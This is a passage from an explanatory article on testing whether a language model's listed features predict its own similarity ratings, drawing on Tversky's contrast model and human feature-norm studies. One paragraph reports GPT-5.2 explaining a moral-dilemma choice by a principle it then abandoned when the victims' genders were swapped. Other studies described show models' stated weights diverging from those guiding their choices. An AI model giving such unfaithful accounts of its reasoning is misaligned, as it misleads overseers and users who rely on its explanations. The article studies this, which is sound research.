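# Whether a language model's self-described features explain its similarity judgements

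## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Since it takes instructions in ordinary words, researchers can give it tasks that psychologists devised for people, such as naming the features of a single thing or saying how alike two things are. An old idea in psychology is that people judge things alike because of the features they know them to have, and researchers can test the same idea on a model.

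A language model might write that a sparrow has feathers, has a beak, is small and can fly; that a penguin has feathers, has a beak and swims; and that a bat has fur, is small and can fly. It might then rate the similarity of sparrow and penguin as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, sparrow and bat as 4, and penguin and bat as 2. These ratings seem consistent with the lists, since the penguin and the bat share no listed features and each shares two with the sparrow. But the features may not explain the ratings. The model could rate sparrow and penguin 5 because both words appear in sentences about birds, and list feathers and beaks because texts describe birds that way, without either output depending on the other.

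### How a model lists and rates

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one of them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one, so the same question gets nearly the same answer every time, and answers vary more at higher temperatures. The model produces ratings in the same way as sentences, so the 5 for sparrow and penguin is just the text it generated after the question. Experimenters can also ask each question in a fresh context, without the earlier questions and answers, so that the model cannot refer to its list of penguin features when it rates the penguin.

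In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 both kinds of task for 30 items, half of them tools and half reptiles and amphibians. Their procedure illustrates what the tasks involve.

A feature list is the set of properties that a person or a model names when describing an item. Suresh and colleagues used the prompt "List the features of a [concept]" at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated it five times per item, which allowed different features to appear. They then split the answers into single features, so "has a long neck" became "has neck" and "has long neck".

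Feature lists leave things out, though. A model that does not list lungs for a sparrow may still answer yes when asked whether a sparrow has them. A verified feature matrix accounts for this with a row for every item and a column for every feature listed for any of them. The experimenter fills it in by asking the model whether each item has each feature, in questions such as "In one word, Yes/No: Are alligators ectothermic?" (Suresh and colleagues set the temperature to 0 here.) For GPT-3, the lists alone put 786 ones in a table of 17,400 cells, and the yes-or-no questions raised the count to 7,845. It therefore matters whether a study uses "features" to mean those the model lists or those it confirms when asked.

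A similarity rating is a number a person or model gives for how alike two named items are. Suresh and colleagues used a scale from 1, "extremely dissimilar", to 7, "extremely similar", and collected ratings for all 435 pairs of their 30 items.

In a triplet judgement, the rater is given three items and picks either the odd one out or whichever of two is closer to the third. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares models with human raters, explains that researchers turned to such choices because people use numerical scales differently. One person's 5 may be another's 3, but judging that a penguin is closer to a sparrow than to a bat requires no scale. Each choice carries little information, because it shows which items are more similar but not by how much. Suresh and colleagues collected 3,600 human choices to place their 30 items relative to one another.

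### The contrast model

Testing whether features account for ratings requires a rule that turns features into a number. The classic rule comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Before him, most theories of similarity were geometric. They represented items as points in a space and treated dissimilarity as the distance between them. Distances must satisfy three conditions: no point is closer to another point than to itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third.

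Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgements of similarity do not reliably behave like this. People sometimes rate a as more like b than b is like a, for one thing. And Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, yet Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar at all, which is awkward if two short distances can never add up to a long one. (Tversky took this example to cast doubt on the law about detours, not to refute it.)

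His replacement, the contrast model, starts from sets of features:

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here a and b are the two items, and s(a,b) is the similarity of a to b. A is the set of a's features, and B is the set of b's features. If a is the sparrow and b is the penguin, A∩B contains the features they share (feathers and a beak), A−B contains the features of a that b lacks (being small, flying), and B−A contains the features of b that a lacks (swimming).

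The function f gives a set of features a number, zero or more, for how much those features count, which Tversky calls salience. The simplest version of f just counts the features. More often, some features count for more than others. If f is additive, the value of a set is the sum of the values of its individual features, which are called feature weights. The numbers θ, α and β, also zero or more, set the relative importance of the shared features, of a's own features and of b's own features, respectively. Only the shared features matter when θ = 1 and α = β = 0, and only the differences matter when θ = 0 and α = β = 1.

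Tversky derived the formula from three assumptions and two technical conditions. He assumed that similarity depends only on these three sets, that it rises when items gain shared features or lose distinctive ones, and that the joint effect of any two of the sets on the ordering does not depend on the third. The second assumption implies that a block letter E is more like an F than like an I, because E shares more strokes with F. From the assumptions and technical conditions together, he proved that some f and some values of θ, α and β reproduce the observed order of similarities.

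The proof takes the features as given, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it to a model's lists. Tversky pointed out that any test of the assumptions also tests the experimenter's choice of features, so if the contrast model predicts a model's ratings badly, either the lists or the rule may be wrong. He also thought that people compile a feature set for the task at hand from a much larger store of knowledge. The features that come to mind for "describe a penguin" may not be the ones that matter for "compare a penguin with a bat". A feature's weight also depends on which other things are in the set. "Real" is useless for telling actual animals apart, but it becomes useful once the set includes centaurs and mermaids.

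Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) observe in *Tversky Neural Networks* that the geometric view of similarity is still standard in deep learning. So a rule that fits people's similarity judgements may not describe how a language model arrives at a rating.

### Three senses of "explain"

"The features explain the ratings" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

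In the predictive sense, the features explain the ratings if they predict the ratings of new pairs. To test this, the experimenter fits the contrast model, or some other rule, to some of the ratings and checks it on the remaining pairs. The language model only has to describe the animals and rate the pairs. It doesn't have to give reasons for its ratings, because the experimenter connects them to the features.

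A self-report is a statement by the model about its own features, reasons or weights. In the weight sense, the model reports how much each feature counts, and the experimenter compares those figures with the weights fitted to its ratings. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes this comparison for choices between options, and gives correlations of about .5 between the weights that two specially trained models stated and the weights that guided their decisions.

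In the counterfactual sense, a feature explains a similarity rating if changing the feature would change the rating. Suppose a model reports that it gave a penguin and a bat a low rating because penguins cannot fly. It should then rate a penguin that can fly as more similar to the bat. If the rating doesn't change, the report was wrong about what the rating depended on.

A formula that uses a model's stated weights can predict its similarity ratings well even if those weights are wrong. For example, if nearly all the flying animals in a set are small, a model might state that flight counted most when its ratings actually follow size. A formula based on flight will still predict the ratings well, because the two features go together. Even without such overlap, good prediction is weak evidence that the weights are right. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*,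 discussed formulas whose weights nobody had optimised. According to Daniel Kahneman's summary of that work, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (2013), a formula that weights all its predictors equally is likely to predict new cases about as accurately as one with fitted weights.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in an open model trained to choose between products, such as washing machines, on behalf of invented characters. Each character had hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers fitted weights to the model's choices and, in separate contexts, asked the model to state the weights. Partway through training, the fitted weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.82, so the hidden weights could have predicted many of the choices. The stated weights correlated with the fitted ones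 at only about 0.25, though this correlation rose to 0.83 with more training. The model was choosing products, not rating similarity, but there is no obvious reason the same gap couldn't occur in similarity judgements.

A feature can also predict a model's ratings but fail the counterfactual test. Suppose a model rates birds as similar only because their names occur in similar texts. "Has feathers" will predict those ratings very well, since all the birds have feathers and the other animals do not. If we then describe to the model a penguin that has lost its feathers to disease, its rating of how similar the penguin is to a sparrow will hardly change, because the name is still "penguin", whatever the model reported about feathers.

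*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real failure of the counterfactual kind, with a moral dilemma instead of animals. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the same principle implied going straight on again. Across the models they tested, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that every model using them to predict the new answer got it wrong, but on average the explanations improved prediction.

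None of the three senses requires the model to introspect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people often have little access to the processes behind their judgements and explain them by guessing a plausible cause. Such a guess can still be right, and the same holds for models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers did as well using only the input. Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish a self-report's accuracy from its grounding, by which they mean that the report arises from the process it describes. An accurate guess is enough to learn what a model's ratings depend on, but it doesn't justify trusting the next report without checking it.

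### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Most later work on explanations has kept this distinction. A self-report is faithful to the degree that it matches what determined the answer.

Feature lists are easily mistaken for faithful explanations of a similarity rating because they are usually true. A reader who checks that penguins have feathers will probably also find the list convincing as an account of the rating, but the check only shows that the list is right about penguins. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in measuring faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also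 doubted that any explanation is strictly faithful, because it simplifies and so must fail somewhere. They thought it made more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

There is some reason to expect language models to do better on plausibility than on faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human feedback, which uses people's preferences among answers to shape the model, may work against faithful self-explanation. This was a conjecture about training incentives, and the paper did not measure the effect.

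Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Atkinson and colleagues use it for the correlation between stated and fitted weights, and Mayne and colleagues for how much an explanation helps an observer predict answers to related questions, so scores from the two studies cannot be compared. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns of a more distant use in research on hallucination, where a "faithful" answer sticks to the text the user supplied.

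Usefulness is another separate property of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing true about how the system decides.

This matters to anyone who treats a model's descriptions as evidence of how it categorizes things. A psychologist who maps a model's concepts from its feature lists relies at least on the predictive sense. A hospital that asks a model which symptoms it uses to group patients, and changes its procedures accordingly, relies on the counterfactual sense. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), an unfaithful explanation can give such users unjustified confidence in the output, hide the ways in which the model fails,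 or mislead them about why it decided as it did. Jacovi and Goldberg's example was a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached the prediction.

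## How well listed features predict people's similarity ratings

A score for how well a language model's listed features predict its similarity ratings means little without a human score to compare it with. If the model's features account for only 40 percent of the variation in its ratings, for example, the features people list may account for people's ratings no better.

Psychologists usually report how well features predict similarity ratings as r², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. It is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, so a correlation of 0.65 gives an r² of about 0.42. It ranges from 0, when the predictions account for none of the variation, to 1, when they account for all of it.

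### Fitting ratings with hundreds of features

The Leuven Natural Concept Database, a collection of Dutch-language data on everyday concepts, contains most of the data needed to test whether listed features predict similarity ratings. Some participants listed features of animals and artifacts, and others judged whether each item had each feature. Their judgements form two matrices, one of 129 animals by 765 features and one of 166 artifacts by 1,295 features. The features range from "is made of metal" to "stands in the crib at Christmas". The database also has similarity ratings for two sets of 25 animals and two sets of 30 artifacts. Each set has five items from each category, such as birds, fish and insects for the animals, and tools and vehicles for the artifacts.

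Zeigenfuse and Lee (2010), in *Finding the features that represent stimuli*, used these data to work out which of the features the ratings actually required. Their rule for the similarity of items i and j was

s(i,j) = c + Σ wₖ fₖᵢ fₖⱼ

Here fₖᵢ is 1 if item i has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, so a feature adds its weight wₖ only when both items have it. The constant c is the same for every pair. Apart from that constant, this is the contrast model with α = β = 0. Zeigenfuse and Lee gave each feature an on/off switch and used the ratings to estimate the probability that it was on. Some features were very important and others hardly mattered, and in all four sets a small subset of features adequately described the similarities.

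The full list's good fit is not very impressive, because a set of 25 animals has only 300 pairs, and a formula with hundreds of adjustable weights has a lot of room to match 300 ratings. A few features fit nearly as well, which is more informative, though the researchers used the same ratings to choose them.

Zeigenfuse and Lee's *Heuristics for Choosing Features to Represent Stimuli* (2010) tried to identify the important features without using the similarity ratings. One of their criteria was cue validity, the probability that an item belongs to a category given that it has the feature. Another was category validity, the probability that an item has the feature given that it belongs to the category. "Has feathers" scores high on both for birds. "Lays eggs" has lower cue validity, because fish and insects lay eggs too, and "can imitate speech" has low category validity, because few birds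 can. The product of the two, called collocation, is high only for features that most members of a category have and few non-members do.

The researchers ranked the features by each criterion and fitted the formula with the top two, then the top three, and so on. For animals, the collocation ranking nearly always fitted better than 95 percent of random rankings. For artifacts, it did about as well as a random ranking. Ranking features by how many items have them was usually the worst method. A simple count of shared features is therefore probably a poor summary of what people know about animals, since it gives "is a bird" the same weight as a feature that almost every item has.

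### Asking about one dimension at a time

The fit is much worse when there are fewer features to choose from. *Feature Ratings and Empirical Dimension-Specific Similarity Explain Distinct Aspects of Semantic Similarity* (Iordan, Ellis and colleagues, 2018) reports that models based on feature ratings fail to explain more than half of the variance in people's similarity judgements of complex real objects, even with dozens of dimensions.

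Their own experiment used ten animals, including a bear, a duck, a snake and a whale. The researchers chose twelve dimensions, so participants rated features rather than listing them. Six dimensions were objective, such as size and furriness, and six were subjective, such as cuteness and "humanness". Three groups of online participants watched short videos of the animals. In the first group, each person rated every animal on one dimension, from 1 to 5. The second group rated the overall similarity of all 45 pairs. The third group rated the similarity of the pairs in a single respect, answering questions such as "How similar are these two animals in terms of their size?"

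Iordan and colleagues first tried to predict the overall ratings from the first group's answers. For each pair of animals, they combined the distances on the twelve dimensions. The r² was 0.12 with equal weights and 0.42 when they fitted a separate weight for each dimension. Some of this increase is probably luck, because fitting twelve weights to 45 pairs would give an r² of about 0.27 on average even if the distances were random numbers. The 0.42 was also calculated on the same pairs used to fit the weights, not on new cases of the kind Dawes had in mind.

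The third group's answers did far better. When the researchers used reported similarity in size, in speed and so on, instead of computing it from ratings of single animals, r² reached 0.94. It would be easy to conclude that features explain similarity almost completely once the experimenter measures them properly. The individual dimensions make this doubtful:

| Dimension | r² between computed and reported similarity on the dimension | r² between reported similarity on the dimension and overall similarity |
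|---|---|---|
| Dangerousness | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Aquatic-ness | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Size | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Humanness | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Interestingness | 0.06 | 0.91 |

On dangerousness, people's comparisons of two animals agreed well with the ratings of each animal alone but did little to predict overall similarity. On humanness and interestingness, the comparisons were almost unrelated to the single ratings but predicted overall similarity very well. Someone asked how similar a seal and a duck are in humanness has little basis for an answer, and may report how similar they seem in general. Iordan and colleagues raise this possibility. If it is right, much of the 0.94 comes from asking people about overall similarity several times under different feature names.

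It may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also split each dimension into its more similar and less similar pairs, and found that the more similar half carried most of the information about overall similarity. That a mouse and a gerbil are almost the same size may count for more than that a mouse and a rabbit are not. Giving the halves separate weights improved the prediction from the third group's answers, but not the prediction from ratings of single animals. People may discount a difference only after they have made the comparison, which a description of one animal cannot capture. (The wording could also be responsible, since the question was how similar the animals were, not how different.)

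### Descriptions in people's own words

In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) let people describe photographs freely, which is closer to what a language model does when it describes an item. They recruited 328 people in the United States and asked them to describe all the important parts of an image in at least five words, leaving out unimportant details. They collected about 15 descriptions for each of 720 photographs, which already had similarity ratings. The photographs came in six sets of 120: animals, fruits, vegetables, automobiles, furniture and assorted objects.

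The researchers then used BERT, an early language model, to convert each description into a list of 768 numbers. Related descriptions tend to get similar lists, so the similarity between two photographs' average lists can be used to estimate how similar their descriptions are. The researchers fitted a weight to each of the 768 positions, and the average R² was 0.46 on photographs not used in the fitting.

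Single-noun labels such as "leopard" predicted the ratings better than the descriptions did. When the labels were converted with a word-representation system trained on a database of commonsense relations, R² on new photographs was 0.63. Labels and descriptions together reached 0.66. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that averaging many descriptions blurs the different aspects that people mention. Another possible reason is that labels convey knowledge that people tend to leave out of descriptions, such as that leopards are related to tigers.

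Labels alone predicted part of the variation in people's ratings. Treating two photographs with the same label as maximally similar, and all other pairs as maximally dissimilar, gave an average R² of 0.31 without any fitting, and 0.69 for automobiles. The descriptions may therefore predict ratings largely because they identify what is pictured, and BERT adds its own information about which words go together.

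### Whether the ratings are the right standard

All this work follows the usual practice of testing features by how well they predict similarity ratings. Verheyen and colleagues cite Dry and Storms's finding that 65 percent of the similarity data sets in research on word meaning come from ratings of pairs. But Dry and Storms (2009), in *Similar but not the same*, also asked whether ratings should be the "gold standard".

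They compared direct ratings with five measures of similarity computed from features. They built spatial maps from each kind of data, placing similar items close together. They then tested how well each map reproduced the similarities it was built from and how well it predicted three other measurements not used to build it. The maps reproduced the feature-based similarities noticeably better than the direct ratings. There was substantial evidence that maps built from shared features predicted the other three measurements better than all the alternatives did.

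The better fit may be partly due to how the similarities are calculated, since similarities that all come from one table of features are bound to be more consistent with one another than numbers people give pair by pair. The outside measurements are harder to explain this way. They suggest that when a person's features and ratings disagree, the ratings are sometimes the less accurate record of what the person knows. But this does little to explain the ratings themselves.

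### What a comparison adds to a list

People describing a penguin are unlikely to mention that it is alive. If all the items are animals, this omission does no harm, because a feature that every item has adds the same amount to every pair's similarity. Zeigenfuse and Lee dropped such features for this reason and let the constant c absorb them. But an omitted feature can matter in a broader set, as "real" does when the set includes centaurs as well as animals. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) describes a result of Tversky's in which people judged Italy and Switzerland less similar when the other countries were all European than when some were American. Someone listing the features of Italy on its own cannot know whether "European" will matter.

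Relations are also hard to capture in a list of features. Medin and colleagues separate attributes, which describe one thing ("X is red"), from relations, which hold between two or more ("X is larger than Y"). A list of attributes also doesn't show which attribute belongs to which part. In one of their examples, one man wears a black and white striped shirt with red and green checked trousers, and another wears a black and white checked shirt with red and green striped trousers. A list of colours and patterns would be identical for both men. To notice the difference, an observer has to match shirt with shirt and trousers with trousers, which Medin and colleagues call alignment. In *Similarity as transformation*, Hahn, Chater and Richardson (2003) abandon features altogether and propose that two things seem similar when it is easy to transform the representation of one into that of the other.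 They report three experiments in which ease of transformation strongly influenced people's judgements.

The deepest objection is an older one from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He argued that any two things share an unlimited number of properties, so calling them similar conveys almost no information until someone specifies in what respect. Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary, because they think the act of comparing determines which respects count. People judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar in the context of pets than with no context.

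In another of Tversky's experiments, people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. The usual explanation is that people thought of politics when they saw the first set, since Poland and Hungary were communist at the time, and of geography when they saw the second. If a person judged similarity from a fixed list of Austria's features with fixed weights, replacing Poland with Norway could not make them switch from Sweden to Hungary. But some of the change in the percentages may be due to vote-splitting, because Norway takes choices from Sweden and Poland takes them from Hungary.

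Comparing two items can also bring up features that people would not have listed for either item alone. Medin and colleagues imagine someone comparing England with the United States. England brings football's World Cup to mind, so the person considers whether the United States has played in it too and remembers that it has. If asked about the United States alone, the same person might have mentioned only basketball and American football. They also borrow an example in which several aunts look at a newborn nephew, and each compares his face with a different ancestor's and finds that ancestor's features in it.

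If people compare things this way, a prediction can fail for at least two reasons. The person may have known the relevant feature but not listed it, which a verified feature matrix can fix. Or the feature may have become relevant only during the comparison, in which case a more complete list of the penguin's features will not help unless their weights can change from pair to pair.

### What people say they relied on

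An experimenter could avoid some of this by asking people which features they used, but Nisbett and Wilson's work is the standard reason to be cautious about the answers. In one of their studies, shoppers said which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The study shows that a person can give a sensible reason for a judgement that had another cause. It doesn't show that people are equally wrong about why a penguin resembles a sparrow, because the task was a choice between products and the influence of position is unusually hard to notice.

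Starke, Larsen and Trattner had 401 people judge the overall similarity of ten pairs of political news articles and say what they had based their judgements on. Most named text features, such as the title. The researchers also calculated how similar the articles were on particular features, including body text and images, and found that such calculations matched people's judgements of news less well than they had matched judgements of films and recipes. People can evidently name a feature easily, but researchers can't tell from the name alone how to measure it or how much it counted.

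### Why the human scores differ

The scores range from 0.12 for equally weighted ratings of ten animals to 0.66 for labels and descriptions of photographs, excluding the 0.94 that came from asking people to compare pairs. Much of this range has to do with the weights. In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, BERT's representations of the descriptions had an average R² of 0.23 before any fitting. Fitting the weights raised this to 0.69 on the photographs used for the fitting, but only to 0.46 on new photographs, so the 0.69 overstates by half how well people's descriptions predict similarity.

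How well features predict similarity ratings also depends on the items being compared. With the same method and fitted weights, descriptions gave an R² of 0.62 on new photographs of assorted objects and 0.23 on new photographs of fruit. A varied set contains many easy distinctions, which tend to raise agreement between almost any two measures. This may partly explain why people's feature lists and similarity judgements for tools and reptiles gave much the same structure in the study by Suresh and colleagues.

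Unreliable ratings also lower scores. The noise ceiling is the best score any explanation could reach given how much the ratings vary, so an r² of 0.42 is a better result under a ceiling of 0.5 than under one of 0.9. *How the mind sees the world*, a summary of work by Hebart and colleagues, describes a model of people's similarity judgements that came close to this ceiling. The model inferred its dimensions from the judgements instead of using features people had listed. When people rated single objects on those dimensions, guided only by example images, their ratings could predict how similar other people would find pairs of the objects. Descriptions of single items can therefore contain much of the information people use to compare them, provided they cover the right dimensions, but people may not think of those dimensions when they list features.

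For a language model, an r² of about 0.45 on new items would roughly match what people's own descriptions of photographs achieve. The same r² would be much less impressive if it came from a dozen weights fitted and tested on the same 45 pairs.

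## How to test a model's feature lists against its ratings

To test a language model in the same way as people, an experimenter collects the model's similarity ratings for a set of pairs, computes a similarity for each pair from the model's feature lists, and checks how well the computed similarities match the ratings. Most of the procedure is meant to rule out misleading scores. A high score can come from an easy set of items or too many adjustable weights, and a low score can come from a badly built table of features.

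### Choosing the items

The choice of items can determine the result. Suppose an experimenter uses 15 tools and 15 reptiles. Of the 435 pairs, 210 match two items from the same category and 225 match a tool with a reptile. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the model's ratings average 5 for pairs within a category and 2 for mixed pairs, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Lists that contained only the word "tool" or "reptile" would give an r² of about 0.69, which is higher than labels and descriptions together achieved for photographs. Among the tools alone, the same lists would explain none of the variation in ratings, because every pair would get the same prediction.

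In *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*, De Deyne (2024) criticises common similarity benchmarks for including both very similar and very dissimilar items, which inflates the scores of anything that can tell the two apart. De Deyne drew each set of three words from one end of this range. Some sets were random, such as hyena, radish and somersault, so their words were only weakly related. Others came from a single category, such as fruits or emotions. People chose the most related pair in each set.

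Word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers based on the texts it appears in, had done poorly on these sets in earlier work. Their predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.52 for the random words, 0.64 for concrete categories and 0.62 for abstract ones. GPT-4's ratings reached 0.84, 0.81 and 0.77. So a good predictor can still score well when the range is narrow, although a weak one will do poorly. But GPT-4 had trouble with narrow ranges in work by Han and colleagues, which De Deyne cites. Its ratings of pairs within a category correlated with people's at only 0.38 to 0.60 for most categories, including tools and reptiles.

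These comparisons are between a model and people, but the same problem arises when an experimenter compares a model's feature lists with the model's own ratings. The obvious precaution is to report agreement within each category as well as overall.

### Collecting the lists

The model should describe each item in a fresh context, so that it cannot consult its lists when it rates the pairs. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, give the same advice for collecting ratings of single words, since earlier answers influence later ones. If a prompt contains several words, they suggest repeating the request with the words in a different order. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the answers probably depend on one another. They also recommend using an API, because chat websites often add hidden instructions and don't let the user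 set the temperature.

Repeating the request for features at a temperature above 0 produces more of them. How often the model mentions each feature can serve as a rough weight.

Differences in list length are a less obvious problem. The contrast model subtracts the features that only one item has, so an item with a very long list will seem unlike everything else. In Tversky's study of vehicles, people listed 71 features for the airplane and only 21 for the sled. One solution is to ask for a fixed number of features. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asks for exactly four properties per noun in one experiment and five in another. One prompt also rules out synonyms, and the other rules out mere associations, such as "cat" for "dog". But a fixed number cuts off features that the model would otherwise have mentioned, which makes the later check of every feature more important.

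### Merging different wordings

A computer comparing two lists will treat "is furry" and "has a furry outer layer" as different features unless someone merges them. With θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, a shared feature of weight 1 adds 1 to the predicted similarity of two animals. If the experimenter misses the match, the prediction loses that 1, and the formula also subtracts 0.5 twice because each animal seems to have a feature the other lacks, so the prediction is 2 lower than it should be.

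In the GPT-3 study, Suresh and colleagues merged different wordings of the same property but kept synonyms separate, which left 580 features for 30 items. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) automated this merging for NOVA, a collection of features that people had listed for 786 kinds of object. They used GPT-3 to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, grouped phrases with similar numbers, and merged only the closest groups. This reduced about 25,000 features to about 20,000, combining "is furry" with "feels furry" but keeping "is hairy" separate.

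It isn't clear that "hairy" and "furry" should be separate features, and merging them would make the feature lists for apes and rabbits more similar. Experimenters should therefore fix their rule for merging features before they look at the ratings. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep whichever mergers improve the agreement between the lists and the ratings.

### Checking every item against every feature

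Checking every object against every feature can add many features that nobody listed for it. When Suresh and colleagues had language models do this for the objects in NOVA, the average number of features per object rose from about 20 to about 700, and the share of features that belonged to only one object fell from 78 percent to 5 percent. Without this step, the contrast model would count many features as distinctive just because nobody had mentioned them for the other item.

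The check introduces errors of its own if the model tends to answer "yes". A model that says yes to everything gives all the items the same features, and every pair gets the same predicted similarity. For NOVA, the researchers found a tendency of this kind in Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google. They measured each model's performance on 6,122 combinations of object and feature on which all the human judges had agreed. A "true" from the model counted as a hit if people had also said the feature was true of the object, and as a false alarm if they had not. They combined the two rates into a standard measure:

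d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes about 1.64. A model that says yes equally often to true and false features gets a d′ of 0, however many hits it has. A hypothetical model with 95 percent hits and 30 percent false alarms has a d′ of 2.2, and a more cautious one with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms has a d′ of 2.7. Caution matters because most combinations are false. NOVA's table had about 6.4 million empty cells, so even a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have added roughly 300,000 false features.

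The researchers had GPT-4o check each "true" from Flan-T5 and kept only those it confirmed. This check improved the results for every model they tried. It suits NOVA, which is meant to record what people know, but is less suitable for testing whether a model's own features explain its ratings, because the table would partly reflect GPT-4o's answers. If the tested model wrongly treats penguins as having fur, that error belongs in the table because it may affect the ratings.

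It would be better to ask the same model the question in a different form. Experimenters can't assume that the bias is towards "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, the yes-or-no form increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often to questions beginning "Do you disagree", where "no" meant agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Questions about legal texts are very different from questions about the features of penguins, but the result is a good reason to measure the bias separately for each model. An experimenter can do this by including features that are plainly true or false of an item, and comparing the yes-or-no answers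 with the model's choices between statements such as "penguins have wings" and "penguins do not have wings".

Models can also reject features that they listed. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce answers about a concept and then judge those answers in a second prompt. On their test of properties, the average agreement was 0.77 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If chance agreement is one half, as it is for a yes-or-no question, the models' judgements matched their earlier answers almost nine times out of ten. The concepts came from exam questions and professional tasks, so the figure may differ for animals. Still, the experimenter has to decide what to do with a feature that the model lists and later denies. In the NOVA study, the researchers asked only about features that nobody had listed for an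 object, so they kept everything people had listed. In the GPT-3 study, they asked about every cell and used the answer to fill it.

### Rating the pairs

The experimenter should ask for each rating in both orders, since people's ratings can depend on which item comes first. Tversky had two groups rate 21 pairs of countries, such as North Korea and China, in opposite orders. On average, people thought the less prominent country was more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. The contrast model allows for this, because the difference between the two orders is

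s(a,b) − s(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

The predicted difference between how similar a is to b and how similar b is to a is zero if α = β or if the two items' distinctive features have equal total weight. If α is larger than β, as Tversky thought it was when people judge how similar a is to b, the item whose distinctive features have less total weight is more similar to the other item than the other item is to it.

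For a language model, a difference in ratings between the two orders might instead reflect a tendency to respond to whichever word comes first. An experimenter who wants to study the asymmetry can check whether its direction matches what the feature lists predict. Otherwise, the experimenter can average the ratings from the two orders and set α = β.

The wording of the question matters too. De Deyne asked GPT-4 to rate word pairs from 0 to 20, with a few examples to show what the numbers meant. In the prompt about relatedness, dog and bone were rated 13, and cold and hot were rated 19. In the prompt about similarity, the same pairs were rated 2 and 4. Dogs and bones share hardly any features, so feature lists would predict relatedness badly even if they predicted similarity perfectly.

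De Deyne's prompts also told GPT-4 to explain how the words were related before rating them. That is a sensible way to get considered ratings, but in this test it would have much the same effect as leaving the feature list in view. Researchers who want to study ratings that follow an explanation should collect them separately from ratings the model gives straight away.

A scale from 1 to 7 produces many ties among 435 pairs. With some models, the experimenter can see the probability of each possible answer and use these probabilities to calculate an average, as Conde and colleagues describe. If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 4.6, which carries more information than the 5 the model would print at temperature 0.

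### A worked example

The next step is to compute each pair's similarity from the features. In this invented example, the sparrow has the features wings, eggs, feathers and flies; the penguin has wings, eggs, feathers and swims; and the bat has wings, flies and fur. We set θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5.

| Pair | Shared features | Features of only one item | Prediction if every weight is 1 | Prediction if "flies" has weight 3 |
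|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow–penguin | wings, eggs, feathers | flies; swims | 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 | 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| Sparrow–bat | wings, flies | eggs, feathers; fur | 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Penguin–bat | wings | eggs, feathers, swims; flies, fur | 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 1 − 1.5 − 2 = −2.5 |

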